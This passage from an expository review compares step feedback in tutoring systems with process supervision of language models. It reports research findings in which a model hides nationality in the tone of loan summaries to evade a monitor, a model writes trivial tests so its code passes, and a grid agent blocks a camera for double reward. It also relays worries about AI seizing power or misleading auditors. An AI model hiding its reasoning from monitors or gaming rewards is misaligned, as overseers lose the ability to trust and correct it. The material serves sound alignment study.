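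Knowing the cause of an error seems to help AI judges more than it helps human tutors. Kong and colleagues trained one judge with rewards for correct verdicts and another with rewards that also depended on the explanation. In a separate test, the second caught 72.1% of the invalid proofs and the first caught 67.3%, but the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is only a handful of proofs. Repeated reading, a simpler method, had a larger effect. When the team had its best trained judge read each proof eight times and accepted only proofs that all eight readings approved, the share of invalid proofs caught rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell by only two points.

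The experts in this study labelled every error instead of stopping at the first, because the first is often a small slip that doesn't affect the proof. The human tutors that VanLehn describes sometimes ignore trivial errors. A process reward that gives no credit for steps after the first error would penalize a sound proof for a typo.

### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

Fan and colleagues, who published TIPS in September 2026, trained the TIPS judge in the table without giving it any step labels. The model received a problem and a solution, wrote out its thinking, labeled each step, and then gave a verdict on the whole solution. The reward was 1 if the verdict matched the known outcome and 0 otherwise. They used GRPO, so when the model found a real error and reached the right verdict, training reinforced both the search for the error and the verdict.

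Training on 3,200 solutions raised the judge's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. Two earlier methods also learned to score steps from outcomes, but they wrote no analysis and reached only 45.3 and 41.5 with 197,000 solutions. Writing out the analysis appears to be essential. When Fan and colleagues had a related model give only the labels, its score rose by 0.7 points after the first pass through the training data, compared with 13.9 points when it also wrote out its analysis.

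Their argument that accurate verdicts must reflect the steps, outlined earlier, takes the form of a lower limit on how much the judge's thinking, Z, must reveal about the true step labels, Y:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

R is the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to think, and D is the true outcome. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model starts to think. The second is the uncertainty due to the judge's error rate, P_e, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known.

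Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally common and look alike before the judge starts to think, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the outcome. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is about 0.47 bits. If the step labels determine the outcome, the third term is zero, and the thinking must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. But if the labels leave half a bit of uncertainty about the outcome, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

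This fits the weaker results for agents, which often fail by omitting something rather than by taking a visibly bad step. After the same training, the judge located 49.1% of first errors in agents' work, up from 43.7%. But the formula gives only a minimum. About a third of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench have right answers, so step labels there leave more doubt about the outcome, yet the trained judge still scored 80.0 on those problems.

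The method can also fail in a way the training score doesn't reveal. With an older, weaker model, the verdicts on whole solutions improved quickly, but the step labels improved at first and then got worse. The model had apparently learned to recognize a bad solution without finding the error. Finding errors more accurately also did little to help the 4-billion-parameter judge choose between answers. Its average accuracy when picking the best of eight solutions was 72.8% before training and 73.3% afterwards.

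### What the written steps leave out

All these judges work from what the learner wrote down. Andes can check the equation d = (v/2) × t but not the three inferences behind it, so a student who remembered the formula from another problem would get the same green mark as one who derived it. Asking students whether they understand is a poor substitute, because those who most need help can be the least likely to report a problem. In a study that VanLehn cites, 45% of successful students' comments on their own understanding were negative, compared with 15% for less successful students.

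A language model's written reasoning can leave out what mattered to its answer, even though it may look complete. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an experiment on loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. A second model monitored the text and penalized any reference to nationality. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

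After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the model's accuracy fell sharply. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When her application listed her as Welsh, the model described a very low debt-to-income ratio, but when it listed her as English, the model warned that she had very little disposable income. Each summary looks like an ordinary assessment, and the pattern is visible only when the two are compared.

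Training pressure on written reasoning can make it less informative, because a model can learn to leave out what a judge penalizes without changing how it reaches its answers. The loan experiment doesn't isolate that effect, however. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The reward for accurate decisions was enough to make it use nationality anyway.

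### The safety case for supervising steps

Even if supervisors can't see everything behind a step, they can choose what to reward. Outcome rewards reinforce whatever produced a good result, including methods nobody would have approved. Process supervision could avoid this by rewarding a step only because people understand it and think it is a good idea, whatever the outcome.

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* by Steven Byrnes (2023) examines Holden Karnofsky's version of this argument. Suppose an AI is working on cheaper laser sensors for cars. It thinks about the project in isolation and proposes a next step, such as sending an email. People audit some of its proposals, compare them with alternatives, and train the AI on their ratings. Whether the project later succeeds or fails never affects the training.

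Karnofsky worries that an AI trained on real-world results might stumble on a way to acquire money, influence or computing power, do better because these help with almost any goal, and learn to keep acquiring them. Training that never uses the consequences of real actions can't reinforce this behavior. Byrnes agrees that the proposal solves this particular problem. He expects the AI to learn to write persuasive and eventually misleading explanations for its auditors, but considers that much less dangerous than learning to seize power.

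One of his several objections to relying on it more broadly is that auditors see the AI's proposals but not the thinking that led to them. In Karnofsky's version, the AI could think for five hours without any human seeing its thoughts, and then suggest one email. Byrnes had originally taken "process-based" to mean that people could see the process, but concluded that this was something to hope for, without a plan to achieve it.

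Another concern is goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. To predict what auditors will approve, the AI has to predict the consequences they care about, and it may come to want some of those consequences itself. Training would strengthen such desires as long as they helped the AI pass the next audit. A capable AI in an unfamiliar situation might then act on them and do something that a bad rating afterwards couldn't undo.

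Byrnes also expects auditing to reduce performance greatly, because auditors lack context. For example, an AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be exactly the right question, but an auditor can't know that without understanding much of the design. Since the AI cares only about its rating, the auditor has to pick this question out from perhaps a million others that sound equally sensible. Byrnes thinks this could require the auditor to redo much of the project.

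These objections depend partly on what future AI is like. Byrnes assumes systems that plan with a learned model of the world and use rewards to learn which situations are good, and he says readers who expect something different may reach other conclusions. He also allows that there might be no disadvantage, or even an advantage, with the AI systems that existed when he wrote.

### Rewarding each step by approval

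Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a that has the highest reward now plus expected rewards later. MONA instead favours the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where s is the current situation, r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can look far ahead, but the training gives an action no credit for what actually happens later.

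Rewarding each step separately isn't enough to achieve this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step also gets credit for later rewards it makes possible. Training can therefore reinforce a harmless-looking first step that makes it easy to cheat on the second.

This happened in a programming task where the model was rewarded first for writing correct tests for a piece of code, and then for writing code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple, for example with the same answer every time, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With the same rewards, the MONA model scored lower in training but did better on high-quality tests it hadn't seen. In the loan task, the MONA model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

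A third experiment used a grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and push both into the hole, which earned the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task at all. Even with very inaccurate estimates, they could find a planning horizon that was long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to obstruct the camera.

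MONA stops working if the overseer's approval depends on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers judged each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and scoring the copy's decision. The model learned to slant its summaries again. This is a problem for the cheaper ways of labelling steps, since labels from sampled continuations also depend on results. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) illustrates the dilemma with an AI that runs scientific experiments. If the overseer approves experiments that produce significant results, the AI will learn to produce false discoveries. If the overseer checks only that the AI followed a plan registered in advance, the AI may never discover anything.

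The design lowers performance because training can't reinforce good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. Byrnes, like Farquhar and colleagues, gives the example of move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played in a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later called it brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have trained AlphaGo not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues suggested monitoring the systems of early 2025 more closely instead of using MONA, which they intended for later systems whose strategies people can no longer check.

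The experiments support the part of the argument that Byrnes already accepted. They don't test his objection about context, since the language-model tasks had only two steps and the overseer needed to know little beyond the text in front of it. The work on step judges gives some reason to take that objection seriously, because judges located errors much more accurately when they could read what came next, and an overseer in MONA has to approve a step without seeing its consequences.

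MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that looks up the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step small enough that an overseer can evaluate it accurately and the AI can't do unacceptable harm before the next check. They warn that the limit based on harm may be strict for very capable systems, and nobody yet knows how small the steps would need to be.

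## When step feedback narrows what a learner tries

An overseer who approves one step at a time can turn down a good idea such as AlphaGo's move 37. Tutoring software that compares a student's steps with stored solutions can make the same mistake on a smaller scale, rejecting a sound step because its developers didn't think of it. Even correct step feedback can hold students back, because a tutor that points out each mistake immediately leaves them no chance to find it themselves.

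In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who build tutoring systems at Carnegie Mellon University, named the underlying problem the assistance dilemma, in which a tutor must decide when to give help and when to withhold it. If the tutor gives away the next step, the student saves time and avoids floundering, but may copy the step without thinking. Students may learn more by working the step out themselves, but they may also get stuck and learn nothing. Koedinger and Aleven called this a dilemma because designers had no theory they could use to predict how much help would be best for a particular student and topic.

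### Immediate and delayed feedback

The most direct tests vary how long a tutor waits before pointing out an error. Waiting also makes the grain coarser.

Schooler and Anderson (1990), in *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*, ran three experiments with people learning the programming language LISP. Participants built short expressions from functions such as "head", which returns the first item in a list, and "tail", which returns the rest. Some got feedback as soon as they entered a wrong function, others only after they completed an expression. The next day, everyone solved new problems without the tutor's comments, although they could still see what their code returned.

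In the first experiment, people with immediate feedback finished the training problems about 40% faster and did as well as the others on the test. But the editor put the delayed group at a disadvantage. Deleting a function also deleted everything inside it, so people who learned of an error late often had to retype correct work. The delayed feedback also appeared automatically once an expression was complete, so participants had no time to look the expression over first. For the second experiment, Schooler and Anderson fixed the editor and showed the delayed feedback only after the participant pressed a key to submit the solution. The third experiment repeated parts of the first two.

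| Experiment | Test errors, immediate | Test errors, delayed | Self-corrected, immediate | Self-corrected, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 23 | 13% | 17% |
| 2 | 45 | 22 | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 34 | 18 | 14% | 34% |

People trained with immediate feedback made about twice as many errors in the last two tests, and both differences were reliable. In the second experiment, they finished the training problems 18% faster but took about 50% longer on the test. Someone who judged the tutor by progress during training would have chosen the version that led to worse test results.

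Schooler and Anderson give two explanations. The first comes from earlier research on physical skills, which found that prompt feedback improves performance while it lasts but can leave learners dependent on it, because they never need to learn to detect their own errors. The self-correction rates fit this explanation, although only the difference in the third experiment was reliable. The second is that dealing with feedback takes up working memory and can push the learner's plan out of it.

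A participant known as RM lost track of his own plan while following the tutor's feedback. He wanted the second item of the list (q a r s). The solution is to take the tail, which leaves (a r s), and then the head of that, which is a. RM thought of tail first, so he typed it first. But LISP works from the inside out, so "head" has to come first on the page, and the tutor told him that it expected "head". He was unsure why but went along with it. When the tutor later asked for "tail", he no longer recognized it as part of his plan and simply complied. He understood the solution only when he looked back over it, and he then solved similar problems without error. The feedback still gave him something to learn from, but he could have finished the problem without looking back, just by following the tutor's instructions.

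These experiments were small, with 32 people in each of the last two, and training lasted a single session. They also measured errors made while working towards a solution, which favours people who have practised catching their own mistakes.

### The programming tutor

In the same year, a larger experiment by Corbett and Anderson (1990), in *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, found no such harm. They had 55 students in a programming class do 20 exercises with one of four versions of the Lisp Tutor:

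- The standard version interrupted at each error, explained it, deleted it and made the student try again.
- An error-flagging version put suspect code in bold but let the student carry on.
- An on-demand version checked code only when the student asked.
- The last version gave no help, though students could still run their code, as all the others could.

The average scores on a paper-and-pencil test were 55% for the standard version and 75%, 75% and 70% for the others. The differences were not reliable, and absences and dropouts had left the groups poorly matched. Adjusting for how students did later in the course, when everyone used the standard tutor, narrowed the gap. But with about 14 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. In a later experiment with a newer programming tutor, Corbett and Anderson again compared four versions.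 The three groups that had a tutor's support did equally well on tests, and students who got immediate correction finished the exercises fastest.

Removing a restriction doesn't by itself get students to explore. In the 1990 experiment, students given more freedom did little with it. Only three of the 11 who could ask for a check ever did. Those who saw their errors in bold corrected 58% of them immediately, although they could have kept going. This may be partly why the versions produced such similar results.

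Close guidance may also have narrowed the gap between strong and weak students, since test scores tracked ability most closely in the group without a tutor and least closely in the group with the standard version. Students who got immediate feedback also judged their own learning more accurately. That complicates the idea that prompt correction stops people from learning to monitor themselves, at least if monitoring means knowing how well one is doing overall.

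The Lisp Tutor also restricted which solutions students could use. It stored one or more roughly optimal solutions to each exercise and treated anything else as an error. The standard version therefore blocked code that might have worked, and it made students enter code from top to bottom and left to right. The other versions accepted any code that ran correctly, but the one that marked errors in bold would still mark a workable solution that didn't match a stored one, then display a stored solution at the end. The standard version differed from the others in both feedback timing and strictness about order, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

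### Accepting reasonable mistakes

In *Fostering the Intelligent Novice*, Mathan and Koedinger argue for changing the model of good performance that a tutor compares students with, rather than debating when to give feedback. If the model includes some reasonable mistakes, the tutor can let a student make one and then guide them through finding and fixing it.

They tried this with a tutor for spreadsheet formulas. Suppose column A lists employees' hours, starting in A2, and B1 holds their hourly wage. The formula =A2*B1 gives the right pay for the first employee. But when the student copies it down a row, the spreadsheet changes it to =A3*B2, which multiplies the second employee's hours by an empty cell. The student should have written B$1, where the dollar sign keeps the row fixed. A conventional tutor would flag the error as soon as the student left out the dollar sign. The intelligent-novice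 version lets the student copy the formula, see the strange results and try to work out what went wrong, and it helps if the student can't.

Students who used this version understood the principles better and were better at applying them to new problems and remembering them later. The missing dollar sign is an unusually good mistake to leave alone because the spreadsheet soon shows the consequences, whereas many errors in a physics solution would only produce a plausible wrong number. The two versions also taught different things, since only one coached students in checking and repairing a formula. The experiment supports letting students make *selected* errors with help available, but it doesn't support withholding feedback until the final answer.

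Designers can also loosen the comparison with stored solutions. *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, 2009) describes example-tracing tutors, which judge a student's work by comparing it flexibly with generalized examples. This lets designers cover many variations without predicting each one, although a student's really new idea may still fall outside them.

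Some other evidence supports giving students more room. Kulik and Fletcher's 2016 review includes one study that favoured flexible exploration, with a moderate effect size of 0.35. But this is only one study, and an experiment with a much stricter tutor found a far larger difference in the opposite direction.

### A required strategy that helped

The physics tutor Andes lets students enter steps in almost any order and doesn't teach a general method. VanLehn observes that its students tend to copy examples. Another tutor, Pyrenees, requires students to use the same strategy on every problem. The student picks a quantity to find, chooses a principle that contains it, and applies that principle to get an equation. Any new unknown in the equation becomes another quantity to find, and the student repeats the process until none are left.

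For the Porsche problem, the student would start with the distance and choose the principle that distance equals average velocity times time. The average velocity is unknown, so it becomes the next goal. A second principle gives it as the midpoint of the initial and final velocities. The student already knows both velocities, so the search ends.

This strategy is a tedious form of means-ends analysis. According to VanLehn, neither experts nor novices use it for physics, and the physics instructors he worked with refused to teach it. He wanted to require it for a while and then make it optional, so that students would fall back on it when they got stuck.

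To test this, one group of students learned probability with Pyrenees while another learned it with Andes. Both groups then learned physics with Andes, which let them solve problems using any strategy they liked. The Pyrenees group scored 1.17 standard deviations higher on the probability test and was still 1.28 ahead at the end of physics.

The Pyrenees group was already 0.69 ahead on the physics pre-test, so not all of the 1.28 lead came from how they used Andes. The early lead may be part of the benefit, because students took the pre-test after some introductory physics instruction, and those who had learned to look for principles may have got more out of it. Or the Pyrenees group may have happened to contain stronger students. Pyrenees also taught a strategy that Andes didn't, so the experiment compares two kinds of instruction as well as two amounts of freedom.

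Still, these results suggest that restricting students doesn't necessarily make them less flexible. Students who were free to do anything mostly copied the nearest example. The rule against copying pushed them towards a method that works on problems they had never seen. The Lisp Tutor, by contrast, made students type code from left to right, which doesn't help anyone solve a new problem. The effect of a restriction seems to depend on whether the behaviour it requires is useful outside the tutor.

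### Rewarding a match with the reference

Language models mostly avoid the kind of interruption that made RM lose his plan, because scores usually arrive after the whole attempt. Developers can reintroduce it by using a judge to prune solutions as the model writes them, as Uesato's team did when it picked the best of 96 candidates for each step. Such pruning may discard a detour that looks wrong at first.

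Rejecting unforeseen routes is a more general problem. It is easiest to see when the process reward is the share of steps that match a reference solution, as it was for Palandye and colleagues. A step matches if its result equals that of an expected calculation. Suppose eight volunteers each pack 5 boxes in the morning and 7 in the afternoon, and each box holds 10 tins. How many tins do they pack? The reference solution might have four steps: 8 × 5 = 40, 8 × 7 = 56, 40 + 56 = 96 and 96 × 10 = 960.

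One rollout solves the problem in fewer steps. It calculates that each volunteer packs 5 + 7 = 12 boxes, which hold 12 × 10 = 120 tins, so all eight pack 8 × 120 = 960. The answer and every step are correct, but only the 960 appears in the reference. Another rollout copies the first three steps of the reference, then adds 10 instead of multiplying by 10 and gets 106.

| Rollout | Steps that match | Process reward | Equal mixture with outcome |
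|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shorter route, right answer | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Follows the reference, wrong answer | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

With the process reward alone, the wrong solution earns more than twice as much as the shorter correct one. If they were the only two rollouts in a GRPO group, the wrong one would get an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1, so the policy would learn to avoid a good method. Adding an outcome reward at equal weight puts them in the right order, because the mixture is

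$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

With λ = 0.5, the shorter solution gets 0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.67 and the wrong one gets 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.38. A small outcome reward wouldn't be enough, because with λ = 0.9 the wrong solution would still score higher, by 0.68 to 0.40. The shorter solution scores higher only when the outcome has more than about 29% of the weight.

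Even the equal mixture rewards the two correct solutions differently. In a group containing all three rollouts, the average reward is 0.68. The shorter solution falls just below that, so training would slightly discourage it. The outcome reward keeps its score above the wrong answer's, but it still scores lower than the reference.

The process reward still produced the highest accuracy in the experiment by Palandye and colleagues, described earlier. More than half of their test questions have reference solutions of only two or three steps, so there may have been few alternative solutions for the reward to suppress. A reward for matching a reference solution should do more harm on problems with many good solutions. A judge that checks whether a step is valid, without comparing it with a reference, avoids this problem if it can recognize unfamiliar methods.

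### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to add rewards for steps without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When an action moves the learner from s to a new situation s′, the learner receives its ordinary reward plus

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

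The discount factor, γ, is at most 1 and sets how much later rewards count. If Φ is high in promising situations, the learner gets a bonus for reaching one and a penalty for leaving it.

The additions cancel over a complete attempt. With γ = 1, the first step adds Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the next adds Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on, until only the first and last potentials remain. With discounting, the same thing happens:

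$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when an attempt ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). Every attempt from the same starting point gets this amount whatever route it takes, so a policy that was best before the addition is still best after it.

For the volunteers' problem, suppose the potential Φ is the share of the reference's four results that the solution has reached, and that it drops to zero at the end. The wrong solution gains 0.25 for each of its first three steps and loses 0.75 on the last. The shorter solution gains and loses nothing. The total for each therefore equals its outcome reward, which is 0 for the wrong solution and 1 for the shorter one. The same holds for the solution that follows the reference. The potential encourages a policy to try steps from the reference, but adds nothing to the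 total reward for preferring them.

An ordinary step bonus has no such refund. Suppose each sound step earns 0.25 and a right answer earns 1. The shorter correct solution gets 1.75, but a wrong solution with nine sound steps before its mistake gets 2.25. The best policy under these rewards could be to write long, wrong solutions. Ng, Harada and Russell recall a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalised for moving away. They also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged in every task.

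Ma and colleagues' progress reward for app-using agents, covered earlier, is close to this kind of shaping but lets the agent keep the reward it has gained when the task ends. In principle, an agent could therefore earn more by reliably finishing most of a task than by finishing all of it less often. VinePPO rewards each step for the change in the chance of success, which follows the same logic as shaping. The chance of success is the potential, and it ends at 1 or 0 depending on the answer, so the step rewards add up to the outcome reward minus a constant.

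The guarantee covers the best policy, not what a policy learns in limited training, and a misleading potential can still steer learning in the wrong direction for a long time. The guarantee also requires the algorithm to credit each step with its own reward and all later rewards. If training credited each step with only its own reward, a policy would again prefer 8 × 5 = 40 to 5 + 7 = 12, because the refund would fall entirely on the last step. Standard GRPO instead gives the whole attempt a single score. With γ = 1, shaping would add the same constant to every attempt in the group, and subtracting the group average would cancel it, so shaping would have no effect.

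### Variety under outcome and step rewards

A reward that doesn't score steps can also make solutions less varied. Suppose a policy solves a problem by a common route in 30% of its attempts and by a rare one in 3%. The rare route will be missing from about 78% of groups of eight attempts. Training on those groups makes the common route more likely and the others less likely, so the rare route can disappear even if it never received a low reward.

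Researchers often test for this narrowing with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Extra attempts help a policy that varies its approach more than one that always takes the same route. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models trained with outcome rewards did better than the original models with one attempt but worse when k was large. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that outcome training reduced variety even on the problems used for training. The loss also spread from problems the model had solved to ones it hadn't, where variety was most needed.

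This limit on outcome rewards isn't fixed. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that training for much longer on a wider range of tasks, with measures to keep the policy from settling too early, produced a model that could solve some problems the original model failed on every attempt. But these experiments compare trained models with untrained ones, so they don't show whether process rewards would have preserved more or less variety.

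In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) made a more relevant comparison, in which step rewards helped models explore. A policy that fails every attempt at a hard problem learns nothing from outcome rewards. Its own chance of success can't be used to identify useful steps either, because it stays close to zero after every step. The researchers therefore measured progress with a second model, called a prover. If the prover's chance of finishing the problem rises from 20% to 50% after a step, the step gets credit for the increase, even if the policy can't yet make use of that step.

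The prover doesn't need to be stronger than the policy. A very strong prover could be a poor choice, because it might solve the problem after almost any step, good or bad, and then no step would change its chance of success much. Training with these rewards was more than 6% more accurate than training with an outcome reward model, and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

Higher accuracy means that the policy found more right answers, not necessarily more ways to reach them. But the prover's judgement at least allows for other methods, since the prover can finish a solution as easily from the 12 boxes per volunteer as from the 40 boxes packed in the morning. A reward that checks for 40 gives no credit for finding the 12.

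## Students who pass step checks without learning

A student can get every step accepted by a tutor and still learn very little. Feedback on steps helps students find their mistakes, but it also lets them guess until something works, and a series of hints usually ends with the answer. Students who get through a tutor this way are gaming the system, though not quite cheating, because they break no rules. An AI model can similarly collect rewards without reasoning better.

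Baker's *Gaming the System* traces the first report of this behaviour to 1973, when students worked at teletype machines. A high-school student later called it "sleazing", but researchers found that too insulting for most publications and adopted the term "gaming the system" in 2004.

### Clicking and guessing

Many tutors arrange the hints for a step in a sequence. In the Porsche problem, the first hint might point to the velocity in the student's equation, and the second might explain how to average the initial and final velocities. The last, known as the bottom-out hint, would give the equation to enter, d = (v/2) × t. Designers include it so that no student stays stuck. LearnLab's *Help abuse* describes students who click through the sequence too fast to read it, then enter the answer from the last hint. They can do this because hints carry no penalty and they can always click for the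 next one.

Other students guess systematically, entering 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or ticking every box in a list, until the tutor accepts an answer. Guessing works when the tutor judges each attempt immediately, allows unlimited attempts and offers few possible answers. Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers*, found more gaming on questions with boxes to tick than on questions where students typed a number or expression.

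Guessing takes far fewer tries when the tutor gives feedback on each step. Suppose a problem has three steps, each with a menu of four options. If the tutor judges each step separately, a student who guesses without repeating an option needs 2.5 tries per step on average, or 7.5 for the whole problem. If the tutor judges only the complete set of choices, the student has 64 combinations to search and needs 32.5 tries on average. Finer feedback narrows the search for an acceptable answer in the same way that it narrows the search for a mistake.

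Checking work in units smaller than a step doesn't prevent gaming either. *Squeezing out Gaming Behavior in a Dialog-Based ITS* (2010) describes a tutor that taught through typed conversation. Its abstract reports that a small but significant number of students responded to the tutor's questions with nonsense or not at all.

### Gaming in the classroom

*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) measured how gaming relates to learning. The study followed 70 students aged about 12 to 14 who spent two class periods drawing scatterplots with a tutor. Two observers watched the students in a fixed order for 20 seconds at a time, using peripheral vision so that nobody would notice. They made 563 observations and recorded gaming only if a student made several rapid guesses or hint requests within those 20 seconds.

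Gaming took up 3% of the observed time, and 24% of students did it at least once. It was the only off-task behaviour that correlated reliably with post-test scores (−0.38). This correlation was about as strong as those for pre-test scores (0.32) and general academic achievement (0.36), and adjusting for both weakened it only to −0.34. Off-topic conversation took up more time (11%), but its correlation with post-test scores was −0.19 and not reliable. If gaming did harm only by wasting time, off-topic conversation should have done more harm.

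| Students | Number | Average pre-test | Average post-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed in more than 10% of observations | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never gamed, pre-test of 17% or less | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All who never gamed | 53 | 49% | 78% |

None of the eight frequent gamers scored above 17% on the pre-test, so the fairest comparison is with the 24 students in the second row, who started out knowing equally little. The frequent gamers finished 24 points behind them, but with so few gamers the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10).

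The observers also had little evidence for calling any student a frequent gamer. They recorded gaming in 3% of 563 observations, or about 17, and saw 17 different students do it, so they must have seen most of those students game only once. One sighting in nine observations was enough to put a student above 10%. Random errors in measuring gaming would normally weaken a correlation rather than create one, but the result still depends on about 17 brief episodes.

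Other estimates of how common gaming is depend heavily on how researchers count it. LearnLab cites a 2006 study by Vincent Aleven and colleagues in which students abused the hints in 36% of their actions in one unit of a geometry tutor. The figure drops to 14% if a run of rapid requests counts as a single action. By a rough calculation, each run contained three or four requests.

Vanacore and colleagues used a program to check each 20-second period in the logs of ASSISTments, an online homework system, for gaming. The program flagged only 4.6% of the periods, but 94% of students gamed at least once over nine half-hour sessions. The classroom observers had watched each student for less than three minutes in total, so they would have missed most occasional gaming.

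### A cause of poor learning or a sign of it

Gaming may cause students to learn less, or students may game because they already don't understand the material. Baker and colleagues suggested two explanations that fit their results. Some students may care more about finishing than learning, in which case they would also learn less when they weren't gaming. Or students may game on the steps they find hardest, which takes little time but makes them miss the practice they most need.

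Lack of interest seemed a less likely reason for gaming the tutor. Students who gamed frequently spent 15% of their time on other off-task behaviour, almost the same as the 14% for students who never gamed. Students who gamed more also talked more to teachers and classmates about the work. They may have been looking for another source of answers, or teachers may have come over when they noticed the gaming.

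One way to tell whether gaming is a cause or a symptom is to make it impossible and see whether the same students still do badly. Vanacore and colleagues did something close to this using data from a randomized experiment on 779 algebra students. One group could request hints, check answers immediately and try again. The other submitted one answer per problem and saw hints and results only after finishing the problem set.

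The second group had no opportunity to game, so the researchers had to estimate who would have. They found which characteristics predicted gaming in the first group, such as low scores on a state mathematics test and rushing through the pre-tests, and used these to estimate each student's tendency to game.

Immediate help raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations among the quarter of students least likely to game, but lowered them by 0.02 among the quarter most likely to. The study's model also implies that, after adjustment for earlier scores and background, the students most likely to game finished about 0.87 standard deviations behind those least likely to when both groups had immediate help, and about 0.67 behind when neither did, so removing the opportunity to game closed less than a quarter of the gap.

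Most of the disadvantage therefore seems to come from something other than gaming. The evidence isn't decisive, because the delayed version removed useful help along with the opportunity to game, and a lost student may do badly without help too. The estimates are also uncertain, with a 93% probability under the model that immediate help becomes less useful as the tendency to game increases.

*Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* cites research in which behaviour that looked like gaming was harmless or even a good way to learn. For example, a student might click straight to the bottom-out hint and then work out why the answer is right, using the hint as a worked example. LearnLab notes that students who click through hints typically spend some time studying the last one. Another student might spend the same time copying it out, and a researcher would struggle to tell the two apart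 from their clicks alone.

### What students think about while gaming

Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct evidence in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*. They recorded ten university students thinking aloud while converting chemical quantities with a tutor that made them complete every step. They divided the records into 117 clips of eight actions each and judged that 39 contained gaming.

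Students spoke more in clips with gaming, an average of 105 words compared with 74 in the others, so they did not sound disengaged. Part of the difference arose because more talkative students gamed more, but the same student still used about 18% more words when gaming.

| What students did in a clip | With gaming | Without gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Read or restated the problem, a hint or feedback | 46% | 24% |
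| Noticed an error | 26% | 19% |
| Stated a plan | 21% | 27% |
| Described an action they were taking | 46% | 51% |

In one clip with gaming, a student read out a hint about where to put a molecular weight, then said, "Let's see what that means. I'll just put 3204 here." In a clip without gaming, a student first explained that getting from moles to atoms means multiplying by Avogadro's number, then did the calculation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that students who game are still thinking, but react to the tutor instead of planning ahead.

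The evidence is better for the first half of that conclusion than for the second. Students did read more of the tutor's text when gaming, but reading hints aloud also adds words, so longer speech doesn't prove harder thinking. Planning appeared in 8 of 39 clips in one group and 21 of 78 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's confidence intervals for planning and for noticing errors are far too narrow for 117 clips from ten people. The participants were paid volunteers, and a researcher prompted them to keep talking, so they may have gamed differently from children in a classroom.

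### Feedback released in stages

If students rush to the answer, an obvious response is to withhold it until they have tried to use a hint. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* with 199 US college students, whose average age was about 32. The students studied a principle for combining words and pictures in teaching materials, then worked on 13 tasks with feedback from GPT-5.

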